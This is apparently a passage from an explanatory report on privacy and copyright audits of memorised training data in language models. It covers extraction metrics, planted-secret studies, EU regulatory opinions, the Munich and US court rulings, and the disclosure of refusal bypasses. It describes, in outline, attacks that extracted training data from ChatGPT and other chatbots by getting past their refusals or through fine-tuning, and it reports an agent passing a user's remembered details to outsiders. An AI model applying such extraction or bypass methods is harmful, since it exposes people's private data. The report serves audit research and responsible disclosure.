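Language models now do much of this grading, with mixed results. For *FORGETMENOT*, two people independently labelled 500 replies, and their agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). After they settled their disagreements, GPT-4.1 matched their labels 99% of the time and a smaller model 94%. The grader had the correct answer to compare with each reply, which makes the task much easier than finding an unknown person's details in free text.

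The grader in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* also had reference answers but did less well. People reviewed ten replies by hand and found that the grader had counted two false answers as leaks and missed one reply that clearly revealed the target fact. The missed leak scored 0.190, just under the cut-off of 0.2, while one of the false answers scored 0.739. Lowering the cut-off would have caught the leak but would not have removed the false alarms. Ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but because the grader made both kinds of error, a person should read some replies on both sides of the cut-off.

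*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models can fail to recognise a human name when it is ambiguous. "Marsh" is also a word for wet ground, so a checker might pass a reply about Odile Marsh but flag the same reply about Odile Johnson. If the checker misses some groups of names more often than others, the audit will make those people's data look safer than it is.

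### The objection that memorised text is a small part of the problem

Even a well-graded audit may measure the wrong thing. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call copying pretraining text "overrated" as a privacy threat. They argue that models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times in a huge corpus, and that much of this text is public anyway. Mireshghallah has also helped develop extraction methods, as a co-author of the Kassem study.

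They consider four other kinds of incident more pressing. Companies can expose users' conversations through breaches or confusing settings, and agents can pass private data to outsiders while carrying out a task. Models can also infer someone's location or age from harmless-looking material, or gather scattered public facts about a person. In one example, a research tool found the name of someone's pet in a comment, and a pet's name is a common answer to password-recovery questions.

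Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. They classified 48.4% as work on training-data leakage and only 2.0% as work on leaks through agents. Later evidence supports their concern about agents. In *FORGETMENOT*, Gemini put 59 of a fictional user's 83 remembered details into emails to an outside recipient at least once.

Counting papers shows where researchers have worked, but not how much harm each kind of incident causes. Someone who defends extraction audits can accept that other risks deserve more study and still dispute how small the risk of extraction is. Half of the copied passages in the Gopher test appeared only once in the training data, as did 72 of the phone numbers. Text that was public when a company collected it may also no longer be public. If the gardening club takes down its page, a search engine will eventually stop showing Odile Marsh's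 number, but a model trained on the page may still produce it.

Mireshghallah and Li also accept that memorisation during fine-tuning is a risk, because companies often train several times on the same small sets of user data. By their account, all the major chatbot providers they reviewed in 2025 trained on at least some consumer conversations unless the user opted out. Finding out whether a model has memorised any private conversations from this data requires an extraction audit.

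## Audits with inside access: planted records, token probabilities and base models

A company that trains a model has the training data, the weights and usually the base model. An auditor with this access can measure memorisation by feeding in a passage from the training data and reading off the probability that the model gives to each token. The model writes no reply, so it cannot refuse. Safety training can still change the probabilities, so the auditor should use the base model where possible.

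A high probability doesn't prove memorisation, because a model also gives high probabilities to text that is easy to predict. The auditor needs to know what the probability would have been if the model had not been trained on the passage, and planted records are one way to find out.

### Planting some secrets and leaving others out

Suppose a developer makes up 2,000 records that each contain a random four-digit code, then adds a randomly chosen half of them to the training data. After training, the auditor tests the model on both halves. Because the split was random, the records left out show how the model responds to codes it was not trained on.

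To test one record, the auditor gives the model the text before the code and calculates the probability of all 10,000 possible codes. The rank of the true code gives its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code that ranks first has an exposure of about 13.3, and one that ranks 100th has an exposure of about 6.6. A code that was not in the training data is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure is below 1 half the time. Exposure can therefore reveal partial memorisation well before the model would output the code.

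Membership inference relies on the same comparison. An attacker gives each record a score and guesses that the high-scoring ones were in the training data. Planted records let auditors check the guesses. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random one left out. An attacker who can't tell the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.5.

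### How many copies make a secret extractable

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, from November 2026, tested how extraction of a record depends on how many copies of it are in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to this data, each between 1 and 50 times, and left out another 1,000 for comparison.

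They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output. Refusals could affect this test, but one of the fine-tuning tasks was to list the personal details in a text, so the models probably refused very little. These are the shares of secrets they extracted:

| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
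| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, and the number of copies at which extraction first succeeded varied between runs. It was 2 or 5 for Llama and 10 or 20 for Gemma 3. A developer who trains once and extracts nothing at a given number of copies might get a different result from a second run.

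Each column of the table covers a different group of secrets, and one group could have been easier to memorise than another. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at every number of copies. They extracted none with one copy of each, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

Training settings also strongly affect how many secrets can be extracted, so the table doesn't show how many copies are safe for a given model. The researchers used the same settings for all four models in the table, and extracted 1.1% of the ten-copy secrets from Gemma 3 and none from VaultGemma. When they chose settings separately for each model, they extracted 94% and 96%. They also extracted about 30% of the secrets that appeared only once in Gemma 3's training data, though this varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's differential privacy covers only its pretraining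 data.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models with differential privacy at epsilon 5 and extracted no secrets in 9,600 tests. The formal guarantee can't explain this result for the most repeated secrets, because 50 copies of a secret raise its effective epsilon to 250, which is too weak a guarantee to rule out extraction.

The privacy protection also reduced accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%. A model that learns its tasks badly might also fail to learn the secrets, but Gemma 3, with the separately chosen settings, lost only 8 percentage points on that test and still revealed none of them.

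Capping the influence of each example without adding noise was less reliable. At ten copies, it reduced the extraction rate for Llama from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at fifty copies, it raised the rate for Gemma 3 from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Membership inference predicted poorly which secrets could be extracted. With the separately chosen settings and no privacy protection, one membership inference test reached an AUC above 0.96 on three of the four models. In the main experiment, the same test's scores were barely better than chance (0.544) at separating the secrets the researchers could extract from those they couldn't.

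### The design of a planted record

A company might fine-tune an assistant on its customer service conversations. In some, the customer gives a phone number and the reply repeats it, while in others the number appears only in the reply because an employee looked it up. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026), a study from OpenAI, reported that this difference can matter more than how many copies of a record are in the training data.

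In one audit, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was fine-tuned to sort banking questions by topic. The training data included planted records in which the reply also contained a random four-digit code. When the customer's message in these records contained the code too, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, close to the level for an unseen code. When the code was blanked out of the training message, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 copies. In both cases, the code was hidden in the messages used for testing.

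If the code appears in the message during training, a model can learn to copy it without learning which customer it belongs to. When the researchers put a different code into the message, the model trained this way copied the new one every time.

This result applies to fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict only the replies. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token, including a phone number that appears only once in a passage.

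An audit can therefore go wrong in two ways. If the auditor leaves the code in the test prompt, the model will output it every time, and copying will look like memorisation. If the auditor plants only records with visible codes, the low exposure will be weak evidence about details that appear only in replies. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced. The frequency study left its secrets out of the input, so its results apply to the kind of record that models memorise more easily.

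Exposure also depends on when in training the model sees the planted codes. The learning rate affects how much each training step changes the weights. With a constant learning rate and eight copies of each code, median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B was 3.7 when the copies came early in training, 8.7 in the middle and 13.3 at the end. With a learning rate that fell during training, as is common, the order reversed, with medians of 8.8 for early copies, 8.2 for middle copies and 1.3 for late copies.

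Planted records also affect one another. Codes with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted code had four copies, but 13.3 when other codes had different numbers of copies, some much higher. Perhaps the model learned from the frequent records to link names with codes in general. The frequency study mixed all its secrets in one training set, so the ones with few copies might have been harder to extract without the frequent ones.

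Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results don't directly measure the risk for real private records. A random code may be a reasonable stand-in for a Social Security number, but they consider it less safe to assume that a model memorises facts about a person in the same way.

### Calculating the chance of extraction

For real records, the auditor can calculate the probability, p, that the model writes the whole true text in one try. To do this, the auditor gives the model the preceding text and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens.

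Suppose Odile Marsh's phone number is three tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 10%. Then p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The standard test makes one attempt and would probably miss the number. But the chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and in 3,000 tries it is about 95%.

Longer targets need a much higher average probability per token to reach the same p. For a 50-token passage to reach p = 0.1%, the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities must be about 87%. Few passages reach this level unless the model has memorised them.

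The standard test can fail even when p is high. It misses the *Great Gatsby* passage because one model assigns a higher probability to an ellipsis than to the full stop in the original. Cooper and colleagues calculated a probability of 14.8% for the version with the ellipsis and 14.3% for the exact text, so sampling from the model would produce the exact text about one time in seven.

Cooper and colleagues use unseen text, such as the newer Wikipedia passages from their false-positive test, to decide how high p must be to count as evidence of memorisation. Suppose an auditor measures p for 99 unseen passages and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorised. The cut-off is then the fifth-highest p among the 99, because a new unseen passage has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. In general, for N unseen passages and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the K-th highest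 p, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

The unseen passages must match the training passages in source, format and length, and the auditor must test both in the same way. When the researchers asked an open assistant to repeat passages placed in the prompt, it repeated training passages and unseen ones equally often. Without the unseen passages, an auditor could have mistaken this copying for memorisation.

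This kind of comparison can detect memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, the probability cut-offs for counting a 50-token passage as memorised were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorised, but a billion tries with the same prompt would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of producing it. A passage below the cut-off may still be memorised, since another prompt might give it a higher probability.

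### What the probabilities show for 200 books

Researchers have calculated these probabilities for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Half of the books were a random sample from Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. The researchers took overlapping passages from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated p for the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%.

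Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with p of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with p of at least 50% covered 43% of it. For the same model, passages with p of at least 1% covered only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it could reproduce nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Memorisation of personal information could be similarly uneven. If a model had completely memorised the details of a few people among millions of records, the average would still be low, and an audit that samples records at random could easily miss those people.

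Results vary with the developer as well as the size of the model. Passages at or above the 0.1% cut-off covered 49% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% and 6% in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers couldn't confirm that those two models had trained on the whole book, so differences in training data may explain the gap.

Prompt length had a large effect on how much could be extracted from some books. With Llama 3.1 70B, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt grew from 50 tokens to 800. As a check, the researchers tested books published after the Llama models' training. In one, a 2025 novel, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the 0.1% cut-off. The highest probability for any other passage was about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

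These figures describe short passages, each prompted with its own piece of the original text. To get a whole book this way, the auditor would normally have to supply half of it. But the researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of a *Harry Potter* novel starting from its first few words.

### Counting near-exact copies

All of these probabilities are for exact copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all versions within five edits of a 50-token passage. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

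Computing the exact sum is impractical because, for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two replaced tokens. Estimating the sum by sampling could take about 100,000 tries per passage. The researchers search for the most probable versions and add up their probabilities, which takes about as much computation as 20 tries. The result may be lower than the exact sum but can't exceed it. For the *Gatsby* passage, it was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

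They also measured how much this matters for a whole set of passages, using Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. These are the shares of passages that counted as extracted:

| Method | Exact copies only | Near-exact copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per try | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The least strict method found about four times as many passages as the standard test. On newer articles that the model couldn't have seen, all four rates stayed near zero, so the increase is unlikely to come from lucky guesses.

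For 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B's chance of producing a copy reached 0.1% only when near-exact copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the chance of an exact copy was zero, because sampling was limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step and the exact text needed a token outside those 40. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The 7-billion-parameter version had only 76 such passages, so exact matching misses much more in larger models.

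For phone numbers and other short details, near-exact matching can cause the same false alarms as word overlap. An auditor could allow small differences in the surrounding text but should require the number itself to match exactly.

### What PrivacyGuard automates

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library from Meta that runs many of these tests. The auditor supplies a model and its training data and, for membership inference tests, similar data that was left out of training. The library runs the chosen attacks and calculates the results in separate steps, so an auditor can try different cut-offs without repeating the attack, which usually takes the most computation.

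For membership inference, the library includes methods that use comparison models. The auditor trains several models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group the audited model resembles. In a demonstration on a small image classifier with seven comparison models, the AUC was 0.61. When the researchers used only comparison models trained without the tested image, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Training even a few comparison models as large as a commercial chatbot would be extremely expensive.

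The library also turns attack results into an "empirical epsilon", a lower limit on the epsilon of differential privacy. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of the training records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Ignoring sampling error and a small correction term, epsilon must be at least

ln(0.10 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 2.3

If the developer had promised an epsilon of 1, this result would show that something had gone wrong.

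A newer method in the library needs only one training run. The developer creates many records and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. The auditor then guesses which ones were included. Under pure differential privacy, the chance that a guess is correct is at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), or about 88% at epsilon 2. If the auditor guessed correctly for 95% of a large number of records, that would show that epsilon is above 2.

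Melis and colleagues contrast this approach with the mathematical guarantee, which they say is often too cautious in practice. But an empirical epsilon only measures how well one attack worked. A stronger attack could produce a higher one, so a low empirical epsilon does not guarantee that the data is safe.

For extraction, the library runs the standard test and also calculates p and the number of tries an attacker would need. Melis and colleagues tried it on 10,000 Enron emails with Pythia-12B, an open base model. In a single attempt, the model produced the exact text for 4.9% of the emails when it always took the most probable token, but for only 2% with ordinary random sampling. However, p was above 1% for 6.8% of the emails, and someone who made 100 tries at any one of these would have at least a 63% chance of success.

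The library can't identify which text is private. Some of the matching text in the Enron test could be routine legal notices or signatures, and the researchers report no comparison with emails the model had never seen.

### Data from later training

Most extraction research concerns pretraining data, but later stages of training also use data that can be sensitive, including users' conversations. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that open models repeat some of this data too. Their prompting method relies on control over the raw input, which users of open models have but users of commercial chatbots normally don't.

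To recognise repeated data, the researchers needed models such as OLMo 2 13B, whose developers had published the later training data. They generated 100,000 texts with this model and searched its fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. Hardly any matches were close enough to count as memorised by a common measure of how many characters two texts share.

They then compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They conservatively estimated that character matching had missed at least 90% of the data the method could extract. In one example, the model repeated a maths question from its training data but changed some of the wrong answer options. The two versions scored 0.70 for shared characters, well under the cut-off of 0.9, but 0.99 for meaning.

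The tenfold difference depends on what an auditor counts as memorisation. Barbero and colleagues set the cut-off for similar meaning by eye and didn't test how often similar but unseen data would pass it. Two arithmetic questions written from the same template could match closely even if the model had seen only one of them.

Checking for similar meaning makes sense for their main concern, that a competitor could copy a company's training data. It works much less well for personal information, because two records with different phone numbers can mean nearly the same thing.

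Some matches were exact. The researchers also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to questions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model repeated some training questions word for word, and the probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training. This surprised the researchers, because the method doesn't directly train the model to write the questions. They don't know why it happens.

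### From the base model to the chat window

Testing only the base model would miss this kind of leak, because the base model was not trained on the later data. An inside audit should therefore cover both the base model and the finished assistant.

Even a clear result from a base model doesn't show what a chat user could get. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reproduced far less of the tested books than the base version did. To assess the risk to Odile Marsh, a developer needs to test the base model to find out whether her number is in the weights, and the chat service to find out how easily someone could get it.

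Outsiders can rarely do the first part, because they usually lack the weights, the training data or both. Planted records have to be added before training ends, so outsiders depend on the developer for those too. Google reported such a test for PaLM 2, its 2023 model. Readers of such a report have to trust the developer's choice of secrets to plant, and experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues show how much that choice can change the result.

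## How regulators, courts and developers treat leaks behind refusals

Suppose a developer finds a person's phone number in its base model, but the finished chatbot reveals it only when someone bypasses its refusals. Whether this counts as a leak depends on which rules apply. European privacy regulators consider how likely someone is to obtain the number. In copyright cases, a German court has held that memorised text in a model's weights can be unlawful in itself, while US judges have paid more attention to what reaches users.

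### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* addresses this question, which matters to developers. For example, if a company trains a model unlawfully but can show that the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use.

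The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of someone getting such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. This must hold "for any data subject", meaning every person in the training data. It is not enough that nobody can read names in the model's weights.

A low average leak rate can't establish that no one's data will leak. Suppose the training data mention 100 million people, and an auditor tests 10,000 of them at random and finds no leaks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 30,000 people.

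However, extraction does not have to be impossible. Regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include the training data, how the developer releases the model, what else an attacker could find out and at what cost, and how technology is developing. If extraction requires a bypass, the regulator therefore has to assess how likely people are to use one. The first ChatGPT bypass would be hard to dismiss as unlikely to be used, because it recovered thousands of passages for $200.

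### What a refusal is worth to a regulator

The EDPB lists measures that limit a model's outputs, which seem to include refusals and output filters, among the evidence a developer can offer. It notes that these measures may make personal data harder to get through queries but may not protect against someone with direct access to the model. It tells regulators to also consider direct access and unintended disclosure of the model, which presumably includes theft of the weights.

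Reliable refusals therefore help with only one of the two tests. The other requires evidence about the weights, such as an audit of the base model or a differential privacy guarantee. Regulators may expect less testing of a model available only to a company's employees than of one open to the public.

The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. Ideally, the developer's records should show who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. If a regulator can't confirm from the records that the protections worked, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and doesn't say how to score refusals, so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same audit.

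### Two drafts from 2026

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted two relevant sets of draft guidelines. The first, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, covers data of all kinds and explains that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a developer with the weights and the training data could easily find Odile Marsh's number, while a business customer with only a chat window might have no realistic way to get it.

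The draft cites a case about a press release, in which the EU's top court considered what investigative journalists could work out, since they were among the intended readers. By analogy, an assessment of a public chatbot should probably consider skilled users who are looking for personal data, not just average users.

Another question in the draft is whether a technique's results are precise and reliable enough to single a person out and treat them differently. This could matter in cases like that of the Gopher chatbot, which gave real phone numbers without their owners' names. But a phone number can be enough to reach someone, and there may be other ways to find out whose it is.

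In the second draft, which covers collecting training data from the web, the EDPB (2026) counts measures against memorisation and attacks as relevant safeguards. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest" to collect such data, which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, expects safeguards, including measures against memorisation, to make developers much more likely to pass this balancing test. For sensitive data, regulators also expect controls such as output filters and restrictions on prompts, according to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*.

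A filter may therefore help a developer justify using personal data even if it can't make the model anonymous. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the draft states that models cannot easily unlearn what they have learned but does not always adjust its requirements to match. Both drafts were open for comment until 30 October 2026.

### The Munich rulings on song lyrics and music

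Courts have examined memorisation most closely in copyright cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending.

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT gave large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions. The court largely upheld GEMA's claims for damages, information and an order to stop.

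RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court found that memorising the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's replies each infringed copyright. If the first finding stands, teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for lyrics would not end the infringement, because the model would still contain the unlawful copy. GEMA's case relied on lyrics obtained with simple questions, so it did not test how the law should treat text that users can get only by bypassing a refusal.

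According to Conventus Law, the court recognised that developers can't easily remove text from a trained model, but still required them to prevent further infringements. Conventus Law suggests output filters as one possible measure. A filter could stop the chatbot from reproducing the lyrics, but would leave them in the weights.

OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The appeal is likely to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first ruling also mentioned a Hungarian case before the EU's top court that could clarify the law.

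In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an AI music company. The case involved six songs, and Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. The court held that the model contained copies because people could get the originals out, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to compressed image and music files that discard some detail.

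An English court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, when it ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English case involved a different kind of model and different evidence.

### What US judges have looked at

In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Neither decided whether a model is itself a copy of the books.

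In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books. But the authors did not claim that Claude had given infringing text to users, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge noted that even prompts designed to extract training text had produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

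The *Kadrey* result fits the later finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs. Authors whose books the model had memorised more heavily might have had much stronger evidence.

### How easy extraction has to be

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will say a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They compare language models with two extremes. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but only if the user types it, so nobody would say it contains the novel. A computer's file system can return a whole novel when given only a file name. Language models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the model and the book.

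Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, because it takes so little prompting to extract the book. They think the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, because their attempts to extract it failed.

The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a book, it seems odd to say that the model already contained that output but not the other 999. And if it contained all its possible outputs, it would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper therefore lean towards saying that the model contains no copy in the legal sense in these cases, although it has memorised the text in the technical sense.

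They also give a good reason for doubt. Another 1,000 attempts would probably produce 999 new texts and the same passage from the book. Even a passage with a probability of only 0.1% may be the model's most probable continuation, and a method that searches for the most probable text can then find it every time. How easy extraction is therefore depends partly on the method, so a better method could change the legal answer even if the model's weights stay the same.

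They suggest that guardrails could also matter. If users can't realistically get a memorised work out of a chatbot, a court might treat the copy as too trivial to infringe. They admit that this would extend existing law, and they cite a study which found that such arguments usually fail. Lemley has represented AI developers, including the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

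Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object to treating a technical property of models as copying in the legal sense. According to Lemley and Cooper, they compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the picture appears only after a separate system builds it. Lemley and Cooper reply that in extraction the model writes the text itself, without a separate system. They would prefer a law that applied only to outputs, but doubt that US law already works that way.

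Bypasses that use fine-tuning raise a further problem because they change the model. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), the computer scientist Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that people involved in current or planned lawsuits want to cite. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text and that the study's longest copied passages are real extraction. But Cooper considers the study's headline coverage figures invalid because they rely on five-word matches and because the prompts summarise the passages the model is supposed to recall.

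Cooper also objects that the study did not report the cost of its experiments. People are unlikely to extract a book from a model instead of buying it if extraction costs far more. Cost could matter to a privacy regulator too, but a phone number has no retail price to compare with the cost of extraction.

### Where the comparison with personal data breaks down

Lemley and Cooper doubt that users would make 1,000 attempts to get text they could find elsewhere. That doubt is reasonable for a bestseller, but someone trying to find Odile Marsh may have no other source for her number and could automate the attempts with little effort.

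Short texts also matter more in privacy cases than in copyright cases. A copied passage usually has to contain enough original expression to infringe copyright, but revealing a phone number can do harm even though it contains none.

Extraction audits and regulators may also treat guesses differently. An extraction audit should discard an email address that the model guessed from Odile Marsh's name. But the EDPB counts statistically inferred information, even when it is inaccurate, among the personal data that people might get from a model, so the same guess could still concern a regulator.

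If a court decides that a model contains a copy of a book, the developer has infringed copyright unless a defence such as fair use applies. But a model can still be lawful if a regulator decides that it contains personal data, as long as the developer complies with the GDPR, which includes having a legal basis for using the data and respecting people's rights over it.

### What developers publish

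Some of the tests that developers publish measure how often a model continues its training text, as Google's did for Gemma 3 and VaultGemma. Meta ran such tests on Llama 3 before the model's chat training, so refusals could not have lowered the scores. Lemley and Cooper cite the reports on Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 as examples of testing that always picks the most probable next token, which can understate memorisation.

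Other tests measure how the finished assistant responds when someone asks for training data. OpenAI's system card for o1, a safety report published with the model in December 2024, describes tests in which the model was asked to reproduce training data and a refusal counted as a pass. The model refused almost every time.

Such a score measures how the assistant handles those particular requests, not how much it has memorised. A developer would need evidence of both to meet the EDPB's two tests.

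### Is the finished product the right thing to test?

The main argument for testing the finished product is that it is what people use. A base model may contain text that no customer ever sees, so publishing only its results could greatly exaggerate the risk. OpenAI's expert found a very low rate of copied news text in ChatGPT conversations, which supports this view for ordinary use. The *Bartz* ruling, in which the judge considered what Claude's users received, also supports it.

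Critics can reply that ordinary use is a poor guide to what a determined person could extract. Researchers have used repeated requests and fine-tuning to recover text that chatbots at first withheld. Odile Marsh has little reason to care that millions of people never ask for her number if one person who wants it can get it.

The case for relying on safeguards is strongest for famous books in a closed chatbot, where the text is hard to extract and easy to buy. It is much weaker for private details, and weaker still when a company publishes a model's weights, because the weights are then part of the finished product.

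## Risks of publishing and using methods that get past refusals

To find out what a determined person could extract from a chatbot, an outside auditor usually has to use the same methods that person would. If an auditor gets past a chatbot's refusals and extracts a person's phone number that it has memorised, others can use the same method to get the number. Researchers call such methods dual-use because they can be used to protect people or to harm them.

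A method that bypasses refusals in a privacy audit may also get a model to produce content unrelated to privacy that it would otherwise refuse. The method Ahmed and colleagues used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 came from earlier research on bypassing refusals in general.

### The method, the data and the knowledge

An auditor who gets past a model's refusals can release the method, the extracted text, or only the finding that the model is vulnerable. These carry different risks, so the auditor can decide separately how to handle each.

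The risk of publishing a method depends on how many models it works on and whether someone can use it to target a particular person. The first ChatGPT bypass produced text about whoever happened to come up, so it would have been a poor way to look for information about a chosen person. Nasr and colleagues used it to recover personal information about dozens of people, and in 2023 they knew of no other company's chatbot on which it worked. They warned that someone might find a way to reconstruct chosen training examples. Such a method would be more dangerous to publish, even if it recovered less text.

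Extracted data remains a risk after a company blocks the method used to extract it. If a paper prints a person's phone number, changing the chatbot won't remove it from the paper. The auditor's files are also a risk. They would be easier for a thief to use than the model, because the auditor has already separated the real numbers from the ones the model made up.

The knowledge that a model is vulnerable is the hardest of the three to withhold, because it is the audit's main finding. Attackers can use it to see where an attack is likely to succeed, but it also gives a hospital reason to reconsider training a chatbot on patients' letters.

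### The ChatGPT flaw of 2023

Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August. They then waited 90 days, a standard period in software security, and published in late November.

In early August, several other researchers independently came across the odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it, so the method was already public. They didn't realise that the strange output was training data, and neither had Nasr and colleagues at first.

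By the time the paper came out, the method no longer worked as described. The news site 404 Media tried it and ChatGPT refused, as the site reported in *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. In December, the site reported that ChatGPT flagged such requests as a violation of its terms.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that explains the study to general readers, distinguishes between patching an exploit and patching a vulnerability. The vulnerability here is that the model has memorised text and can be made to output it, and an exploit is one way of making it do so. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*, the researchers said that OpenAI had blocked the exploit without fixing the vulnerability. Their later fine-tuning experiments support this, since gpt-3.5-turbo again reproduced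 large amounts of its training data.

Disclosure led to a repair in this case, and Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for working with them on it. The repair changed the model's refusals but left the memorised text in place.

### The four chatbots of 2025

Ahmed and colleagues found in August 2025 that their procedure could extract books. On 9 September, they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results and plan to publish. The first three acknowledged the message. On 29 November, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

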